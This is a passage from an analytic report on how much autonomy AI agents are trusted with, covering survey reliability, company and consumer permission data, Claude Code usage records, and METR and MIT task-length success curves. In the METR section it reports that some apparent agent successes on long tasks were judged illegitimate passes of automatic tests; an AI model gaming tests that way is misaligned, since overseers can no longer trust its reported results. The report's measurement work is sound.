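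Shao and colleagues warn that workers may not know what current AI can do, and that some may not answer honestly because they fear for their jobs. Both problems would push up workers' ratings of how much human help agents need. The experts' ratings could be too low, because a job looks simpler to someone who has never seen its difficult cases. But fear for one's job can't explain the ratings from aerospace engineers and public relations specialists, who thought agents needed less help than the experts thought.

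When workers think a task needs more human involvement than experts think it does, a sensible first step would be to ask the workers what they expect to go wrong.

### How much one task's rating is worth

Shao and colleagues measured agreement among the experts with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' alpha was 0.539 for what agents could do and 0.511 for human involvement, which means they disagreed about half as much as they would have if the ratings had been random. Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667.

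*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some idea of what moderate agreement looks like on this scale. Two researchers used H1 to H5 to grade how much 20 people had delegated to AI in recorded sessions. The researchers chose the same level for half of the sessions and were never more than one level apart. Their agreement was 0.65 on weighted kappa, a related measure. They had the advantage of grading completed work, whereas WORKBank's experts had to imagine it.

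A one-level difference matters most at the bottom of the scale, where H1 means an agent can work alone and H2 means it needs some help. Shao and colleagues gave each task the level that most of its raters chose, but when one of two experts chooses H1 and the other H2, there is no majority. A single task's H1 rating is therefore too uncertain to justify removing supervision. The ratings are more useful for comparing large groups of tasks, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

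The workers' ratings of individual tasks are even less certain. After accounting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes in a statistical model, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire for automation. The other 95% came from differences between people rating the same task, or from chance.

Averaging the ratings for each task reduces the noise, but not enough to make the averages reliable. The survey collected 7,016 ratings, which is at most about eight per task. In the model, the variance between tasks is 0.066 and the remaining variance is 1.254. Averaging over eight raters reduces the remaining variance to 1.254 ÷ 8, or 0.157. Real differences between tasks would then account for 0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 0.157), or about 30%, of the variation in the averages, and the other 70% would depend on who happened to answer.

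The top and bottom of the list are especially vulnerable to chance, since an extreme average is easier to reach with few raters. Three people could produce the emergency dispatchers' 4.67 if two chose 5 and one chose 4. Tax preparers may well want an agent to schedule appointments, but another ten would be unlikely to give that task a perfect score.

Shao and colleagues also ran the model on 238 tasks where workers agreed most and the averages were far from the middle. The share due to the task rose from 5% to about 40%, but a rise was almost certain because they had selected the tasks for agreement and extreme scores. The four zones had nearly the same shares of tasks in this smaller set as in the full one, so the overall proportions are probably more reliable than the position of any one task.

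This noise also makes the correlation between desire and capability look weaker than it is. A rough correction, assuming eight workers and two experts per task, would raise it from 0.17 to nearly 0.4. That correlation would still be modest, leaving many tasks that people want to hand over but agents do badly.

### Tasks that feel pointless

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, looked more closely at why workers want to give up some tasks. The anthropologist David Graeber had argued that many people have jobs they privately consider pointless, and the researchers applied his idea to single tasks. In their study, 202 US workers gave 620 ratings of 171 O\*NET tasks from 22 occupations. For each task, workers rated five statements, including that the task feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it, and that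 they do it only for bureaucracy or appearances. The answers were consistent enough to combine into one score.

The workers also answered WORKBank's questions about desire and human involvement. For each standard deviation increase in how pointless a task felt, their desire to hand it to AI rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale, and their estimate of how much human involvement it needed fell by 0.216 points. The second effect is small, because a task would have to feel more than four standard deviations more pointless for that estimate to drop one whole level.

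Ghia and colleagues conclude that pointless tasks are both unwanted and suitable for agents. Their claim about suitability is doubtful because the same workers supplied both ratings, and workers sick of a task may be inclined to think it needs little care. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived feasibility, without expert ratings or tests of agents. In WORKBank, workers rated desire for automation and AI experts rated capability, and the connection between the two was much looser.

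A task can also feel pointless and still matter. One nurse in the study found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful and recording patients' vital signs less so, yet a wrong blood pressure reading could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. Workers also tended to find processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents pointless, though mistakes in either could be expensive. Ghia and colleagues warn that such tasks may serve compliance or accountability. For these tasks, workers cared less about explanations and preferred agents that were fast, simple and decisive. Agents that explain less might suit the person handing over the work, but they would make errors harder for anyone else to find.

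### Newer ratings

WORKBank's experts do not appear to have rated the tasks again. Stanford SALT Lab lists later projects on the website but no second round of ratings, and the *AI Index Report* of April 2026 still used the original data. Stanford HAI's article reports that the researchers think the work needs continual updating.

The most recent ratings of O\*NET tasks come from AI models. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had two language models rate all 18,796 tasks in O\*NET release 30.2, judging them against the agents publicly available in October 2026. The models chose among four levels:

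- **L0:** the agent has no meaningful role.
- **L1:** a person does the task with step-by-step help from AI.
- **L2:** the agent does substantial parts alone, but a person must perform an essential step or review and correct the work before use.
- **L3:** the agent completes the whole task to the standard of a competent worker, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weighted the tasks by employment in 146 countries and estimate that agents could take over at least part of the work in tasks that make up 35.2% of working time. Tasks at L3 made up only 2.5%. Full delegation was most common for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

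The 2.5% figure covers all work, including farming and crafts, while WORKBank, whose experts put 16 of 104 occupations mainly at H1, left out tasks that need physical action. The rules for L3 also differ from those for H1, so the two results don't show that agents have got worse since WORKBank. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño asked the models to judge technical feasibility regardless of the law, but they list legal responsibility among the barriers that keep a task below L3. A model could therefore have rated a tax form L2 because a person must sign it, even if an agent could fill it in perfectly.

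The new index ranks occupations in almost the same order as a well-known earlier index of how much language models could speed up each occupation's work, with a correlation of 0.93. Its main value is that it separates partial from full delegation and records the obstacles to delegation.

Ratings by models instead of experts are cheap enough to repeat every few months, but they depend on how well models judge work. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared two models' ratings with 45,796 ratings by workers. On the quality of AI answers to work tasks, the correlation was never above 0.17. The models did better on several characteristics of the tasks and on how long the tasks take, which is closer to what models rate for the delegation index.

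Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also had people rate 300 tasks blind, and these ratings agreed closely with the models' (weighted kappa 0.85). This is good evidence that people and models understand the four levels in the same way, but weaker evidence that the levels they assigned are correct, because neither tested the tasks on an agent.

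## What companies, developers and consumers let agents do alone

Permission should be better evidence of trust than a survey rating, because a company that lets an agent change its live software can lose customers if the agent makes a mistake, while a worker who wrongly says an agent could do a task alone loses nothing. Surveys from 2026 suggest that about a third of companies using autonomous agents already let them make some changes to live software without a person's approval. However, many of these surveys mix what companies allow with what they plan to allow, and the best records of actual use come from a company that sells agents.

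### How far companies trust agents

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders around the world. Of these, 6% fully trusted agents to run their core business processes autonomously, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised uses or non-core processes (Lichtenberg, 2025, *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*).

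The 6% doesn't measure how many companies let agents work alone. A company whose agent pays small invoices unchecked would probably belong with the 43%, because small invoices are a routine task. Most respondents were also judging agents their company had little experience with, since only 9% said it had fully deployed them. Just 12% said their risk controls were fully in place, and a company without them would have good reason to withhold full trust from even a very capable agent.

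Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the research. The report's remedy for low trust is software that connects agents to company systems under central control, so a low trust figure could help Workato's sales.

Survey answers from this period also changed within months. PYMNTS (2026), a business news and research company, reports that nearly all the firms it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give agents any meaningful authority. By November, nearly 40% of product leaders would allow some autonomous access. The August survey covered only 60 product chiefs, all at US firms with revenues of at least $1 billion (PYMNTS, *From Zero to Beta*, 2025), but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise. A looser standard in November might explain part of it, because an agent that can only read a sales database has some autonomous access but hardly any authority.

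*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes agents at Duke Energy, a US utility, that coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid. Engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

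### Did companies become more cautious in August 2026?

In its regular surveys, the technology news site VentureBeat asks more precisely whether respondents' organisations let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated tests alone, which counts as unsupervised work.

Plumb reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed such changes or were working to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and the July sample size comes from a summary by Renascence, a consultancy.

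| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total respondents | 157 | 108 | 140 |
| Allow or plan production changes on automated tests alone | About 67% | 75% | 56% |
| Had an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then fail in front of customers | 50% | 49% | 61% |

Whether the drop from July to August could be noise depends on how many people answered. In August 16% of the 140 respondents had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. If the same proportion applied in July, about 91 of the 108 would count. The standard error of the difference is then:

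√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 91 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 118) ≈ 0.064

This gives the 19-point fall a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true fall would be between about 6 and 32 points. With random samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

But the samples weren't random. Each month a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members chose to take part, and the groups may have differed in ways the formula doesn't account for. Plumb considers one such difference, the share of respondents who make the final decision on AI purchases, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This can't explain the fall, because these decision-makers were more permissive than the rest in July, at 88%, so having more of them in August should have raised the overall figure. Among decision-makers alone, the figure fell to 61% in August.

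Plumb also reports that use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% of respondents in July to 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so VentureBeat probably reached a different mix of companies in August. If so, the different mix may also explain some of the apparent loss of trust.

June's result also makes the fall look less dramatic. If VentureBeat calculated the June result on a similar base, the rise from June to July and the fall from June to August are both within a margin of about 12 points. July may have been an unusually high month. The three surveys are only weak evidence that companies became more cautious over the summer.

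The headline figure includes organisations that only plan to allow unreviewed production changes, so the share that already allow them is more informative. In August, 32% of respondents with autonomous agents said their organisation already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% said their organisation was working towards allowing them, while 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

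Companies also permit automation they don't fully trust. According to Renascence, only 13% of July's respondents trusted automated evaluation, but 75% of those with agents allowed or planned to rely on it for some changes. This can be reasonable if the changes are small and easy to undo. Failures in front of customers may have made some companies reconsider by August, but Plumb notes that the survey can't show why their answers changed. The August failure figure covers only organisations that test agents before release.

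### Developers and consumers

Developers gave similar answers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of technology professionals. Salivio reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 37% used them daily. Yet 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% said agents were blocked from making unapproved system changes.

The 60% fits VentureBeat's August result, in which about two-thirds of respondents with agents did not yet allow unreviewed changes to live software. The 63% is harder to interpret because "human intervention" could mean approving every step or answering one question about the request. A developer who lets an agent write a whole feature and then reads the code might reasonably count that as intervention or not.

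Consumers are more reluctant, especially about money. The market research firm Conjointly surveyed 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 for its regular Brand Tracker. It asked which of ten everyday activities they would let a personal AI agent carry out without checking with them first. Half chose none. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, gives the shares for six of the activities:

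| Activity | Would allow it without approval |
|---|---|
| Adding items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiating a lower bill | 19% |
| Managing a calendar | 17% |
| Making a restaurant reservation | 17% |
| Booking flights or holidays | 8% |
| Making a purchase | 7% |

Making shopping lists understandably came first, since a wrong item costs nothing until somebody buys it. More surprisingly, people preferred using an agent to negotiate a bill over using one to book a table. They may have assumed that the worst outcome was keeping their current bill, but a careless agent could also agree to a longer contract.

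These percentages partly measure interest in the product. In the same survey, 51% said they wouldn't consider using a personal agent, and people who don't want an agent have little reason to trust one with their calendar. About half of respondents would allow an agent at least one activity. Of those, about half would let it handle the shopping list and about one in seven would let it buy something.

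Answers also varied by age and country. In Australia, 65% of people over 55 would allow none of the ten activities. Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions, and 40% would allow none. With samples of this size, the 10-point gap between the countries is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Work that people have handed to AI

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual behaviour, although it still relies on workers' own reports. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults from 10 to 19 July 2026. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random, so the results should represent US workers much better than a survey of a website's readers represents companies.

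Epoch AI chose ten common tasks based on O\*NET. For each task, it asked workers whether AI now handled all or nearly all of something they or their teams used to delegate to a colleague or contractor. One in five respondents said yes for at least one task. Data analysis was the most common (7.1%), ahead of reading documents for work (5.7%) and record-keeping (5.3%).

The order partly reflects how many people do each task. Maintaining records ranks third for work taken from other people even though only 25% of the many workers who do it use AI for it, the lowest share for any of the ten tasks. Relatively few people design software, but 57% of them use AI for it, and 10% say AI does all or nearly all of the work, compared with less than 7% for every other task.

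Even when AI has replaced a colleague, somebody usually checks the result. Workers left only 6% of AI outputs unchanged. They made minor edits to about 60% and more extensive revisions to another 27%, so a person must have looked at 87% or more of the outputs before using them. Someone probably read some of the unchanged 6% too.

Workers reported that AI saved time on 53% of tasks where it did most or all of the work, compared with 37% where it did only part. Checking a finished result may be quicker than working alongside an AI tool, or people may hand over whole tasks only when AI is already good at them. Epoch AI doesn't try to decide between these explanations. About one in six tasks took longer than before, however the work was divided.

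The survey covers all AI tools, including chatbots that can't take actions. A worker who asks a chatbot to summarize a contract has delegated some reading but hasn't let an agent do anything alone.

### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did rather than their recollections. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers. The paper covers sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, so its results describe older models and habits.

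A Claude Code "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to about 45 minutes over the three months to early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic concludes that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle. It cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The five hours are a person's working time, while the 45 minutes are the agent's, so a fast agent might do five hours of human work in one short turn. METR's estimate also uses a 50% success rate, and a programmer would be unwise to leave an agent alone on a task it fails half the time.

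Other evidence for the claim is better. The longest turns grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the models' abilities. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

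By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, interrupting when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since users who approve every step have less need to interrupt. But an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment, and there is no record of how many of the other 91% of turns anyone watched. People who reach 750 sessions must also like the tool, and may have trusted it more from the start. Automatically approved work is also still supervised if the programmer reads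 the changes before releasing them.

Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, in 12% it asked for passwords or other access, and in 11% it asked for approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, its users therefore acted as consultants about twice as often as they acted as approvers.

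### Agents outside programming

To study a wider range of agents, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the service other companies use to build on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

Both figures are uncertain. Claude classified the calls, and a check by Anthropic's researchers found that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The true share with a person involved could therefore be lower than 73%. It could also be higher, because a customer's staff might review an agent's output later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

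The 0.8% is a share of actions, so it is a poor guide to how many tasks end in something irreversible. For example, an agent might look up 199 records and then email a customer about a disputed bill. The email can't be taken back, so the task ends in something irreversible even though only 0.5% of the agent's actions were.

Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users, who grant agents more freedom, may bring the harder tasks.

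In a later study of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and Claude Code, researchers found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This doesn't show that people skip checking the work, because someone who asks Claude to draft a letter to a landlord can read the draft before sending it.

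### Which parts of AI research agents do alone

AI developers are probably the most experienced users of agents. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes how researchers at two institutes in China built a small language model with agents helping at every stage. Nine core contributors each rated how far they trusted agents with 11 types of task, and the team then agreed on a level for each type.

They used a five-level scale. At L1 the AI helps with single steps, and at L2 it follows procedures people have specified. At L3 it adapts routine work on its own but needs approval for important decisions. At L4 it plans, acts and tries again within goals and limits people set, and at L5 it also chooses the research goals. L4 is therefore the lowest level at which an agent can make important decisions unsupervised.

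| Type of task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Managing shared computers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Writing low-level routines for the chips | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Acquiring data | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
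| Generating synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Cleaning data | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Designing the training and inference software | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Designing learning algorithms | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Designing the model's architecture | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |

Ratings are higher for running experiments than for designing models. Of the 18 ratings for experiments and deployment, 16 are L4 or higher, while none of the 18 for architecture and learning algorithms is above L3. If a training run crashes, the agent that launched it finds out quickly. A poor choice of architecture might show up only after weeks of expensive training, and the team would then have to work out whether the architecture was the cause.

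The line between L3 and L4 is much less certain. For four types of task, most contributors chose L4 but the team settled on L3. Seven of the nine contributors chose L4 for model evaluation and eight chose it for deployment, yet the team placed deployment a level higher. The team describes the agreed levels as consensus judgements informed by the ratings, and the discussion may have made the team more cautious.

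Contributors to the same project also sometimes disagreed sharply. One rated model evaluation L1, while seven rated it L4. Another contributor's rating was the highest, or tied for the highest, on all 11 types of task. All nine had helped build the way of working they were rating, and the team stresses that the levels describe autonomy, not the quality of the results.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't measure unsupervised work. The estimate also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may count too much work as led by Claude.

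If Anthropic's work resembles the ZGCM team's, much of the 26% could be running experiments and fixing failures, with people still choosing the research direction. Claude has also been getting better at such choices. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its success rate, measured against a human researcher's choice, rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

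METR examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

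## How success falls as tasks get longer or more complex

An agent that can match an invoice with its order may still fail to close a company's monthly accounts, which takes a person several days. Researchers have found that success falls at different rates as tasks get longer. In software, one model completed 80% of 25-minute tasks but only half of those that took a little over two hours. On written work from ordinary occupations, models did only slightly worse at ten-hour tasks than at ten-minute ones.

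A company can get more reliable work by giving an agent shorter tasks where success falls steeply with task length, but where success hardly falls, short tasks need checking almost as much as long ones.

### METR's time horizon

Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours rests on a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if two people took one hour and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly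 uses experts' estimates.

An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

logit(p) = a − b × log₁₀(T)

Here T is the task's length and p is the chance of success. Logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. The number b sets how steeply success falls. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

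*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points give a b of about 1.9, so making a 25-minute task ten times as long would have cut GPT-5's chance of success from 80% to about 38%.

A two-hour horizon refers to two hours of a person's work, not the agent's, and the agent's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

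METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. In a real multi-hour task, such as debugging a complex system, each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before.

### The figures for 2026

The longest measured horizons grew very quickly between 2025 and 2026.

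| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the figure literally, although she works at METR. The task set contains few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses than measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes expanding the set from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even then, few of the tasks were hard enough to test the latest models. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

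*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The table's last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information and adds that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The working week it reports is presumably a 50% horizon. In January, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

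The rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) tested the effect of errors in the human timings. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but every variation tested changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

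The horizons also come from unusually tidy tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by software. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. The people METR timed had never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Somebody who knew the project might need much less time.

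An agent can pass an automatic test without doing the work. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR looks for such cases and re-scores the ones it finds, but a company whose agent works unsupervised may have nobody checking for them.

Two tasks in the November update show that success depends heavily on the kind of work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can complete a week's programming could therefore still be a poor choice for deciding which software to build.

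*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with OpenAI's and Google's results on their internal research work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of scores on a combined benchmark scale into METR-style horizons. But METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so the longest horizon may not apply to a particular company's work.

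### Why a 50% success rate is not enough

An agent still fails one attempt in five on tasks at its 80% horizon, and if nobody checks its work, those failures take effect. The newest models have no published 80% figures, but METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours.

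A 95% standard shortens the horizon much further. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 95% horizon of less than four minutes. If the 40-hour model's curve is equally steep, its 95% horizon is about an hour. These are rough guesses, because few tasks show where failures become rare. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

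The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a method that allows a curved relationship between task length and difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily at other lengths. If that is right, replacing a 30-minute software task with a five-minute one would barely improve reliability, while replacing a five-hour task with a 30-minute one would improve it a lot.

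Errors also compound when one task depends on another. Suppose closing the monthly accounts takes 20 tasks, each of which uses the result of the one before. If an agent has a 95% chance of success at each, the chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

An agent that succeeded at each task 99% of the time would have an 82% chance of finishing the accounts correctly. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to succeed at each task about 99.7% of the time.

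This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. An agent that always succeeded at 19 of the tasks and always failed at the twentieth would also average 95%, but it would never finish the accounts. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that failures commonly cluster in this way. This can help the company, because once somebody finds the task that always fails, a clerk can do it and leave the rest to the agent.

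Compounding error rates predicts success less well within a single long task. If GPT-5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate, its success rate would have fallen from 80% on 25-minute tasks to 29% on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, but the measured rate was 50%. Agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes, and some tasks that take a person a long time are not hard for an agent.

Splitting a task into pieces helps if a person or an automatic test catches a failed piece before the next one begins. Without such checks, the same arithmetic gives five or six 25-minute pieces, each with an 80% chance of success, only about a 29% chance of all succeeding, which is worse than letting the agent attempt the whole task at once.

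### Written work from ordinary occupations

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), from MIT's FutureTech group, tested AI models on a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took task statements from O\*NET, used GPT-4 to keep those where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each task. One five-minute example was to split a restaurant table's bill into three checks with the correct taxes. Another, which takes about a week, was to design a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a factory.

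The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five models' answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,205 ratings.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant that the answer needed no edits to be minimally sufficient, an 8 that it was of average quality without edits, and a 9 that it was of superior quality. Mertens and colleagues count a score of at least 7 as success, and 60% of answers reached it. Their fitted curve is:

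logit(p) = 1.09 − 0.31 × log₁₀(T)

The paper does not state the unit of T, but it is almost certainly minutes. At the median task length of 2.5 hours (150 minutes), the curve gives a 60% chance of success, which matches the average. If T were in hours, it would give 72%. For a one-hour task, log₁₀(60) is 1.78, so the log-odds are 1.09 − 0.31 × 1.78 = 0.54, which is a 63% chance of success. The table adds two other task lengths and the curves for the stricter standards.

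| Standard, without edits | Ten minutes | One hour | Ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 69% | 63% | 56% |
| Average quality or better | 58% | 52% | 45% |
| Superior quality | 31% | 28% | 23% |

Making a task 60 times longer, from ten minutes to ten hours, lowers the success rate by only 13 percentage points at the lowest quality standard. Requiring average quality instead lowers it by about 11 points at any of the three task lengths. A company deciding whether to let an agent do written work unsupervised should therefore consider the required quality at least as carefully as the task's length.

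These averages include some weak models, such as Llama 2 7B. For the best models of the third quarter of 2025, the estimated success rate fell from 79% on five-minute tasks to 60% on 24-hour tasks. None of the models is from 2026, so current models would probably score higher. The slope may have changed less, since it was almost the same for models from before 2025 (−0.31) as for newer ones (−0.32).

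Success also varied by type of work, from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for installation, maintenance and repair. It was 56% for computer and mathematical work and 63% for office and administrative work. The repair figure covers only written parts of the work, such as a plan for diagnosing a fault, not the repair itself. Each example had five ratings, so the 250 legal ratings cover only about 50 examples and the 120 repair ratings only about 24. The gap between legal and repair work is probably real, but its size is uncertain with so few examples.

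Success fell with task length by more than chance could explain in only six of the 22 occupation groups. Personal care and service had by far the steepest fall, with a slope of −0.93. In legal work the slope was −0.04, so a short legal task was about as likely to go wrong as a long one.

The study tested written answers, and none of the models acted as an agent. Each example had to contain all the necessary information, and answers could be at most 700 words long. A model checking an invoice in such a test would find the matching order in the prompt, whereas an agent would have to find it in the company's records and then enter the result. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge leaving out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

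### Why one curve is steeper than the other

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08, more than three times as steep as the −0.31 of their own MIT curve. If success starts at 60%, making tasks ten times longer would reduce it to 52% on the MIT curve and 34% on the METR curve.

METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, which models almost always get right, but the slope was still −0.99 when the MIT researchers removed the shortest tasks. They also considered whether combining strong and weak models in one calculation had flattened their own curve, but their curves for single models were not systematically steeper than the combined one. Combining models does seem to flatten the curve in METR's data, where GPT-5's results alone imply a slope of about −1.9.

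The explanation they favour is that the two sets contain different kinds of work. METR's software tasks usually have a right answer, such as finding a particular bug, while a presentation or a training plan can be good in many ways. Mertens and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could matter. A task contains a number of critical steps, N, and the attempt fails at the first fatal mistake. The number of steps grows with the task's length:

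N = N₀ × T^γ

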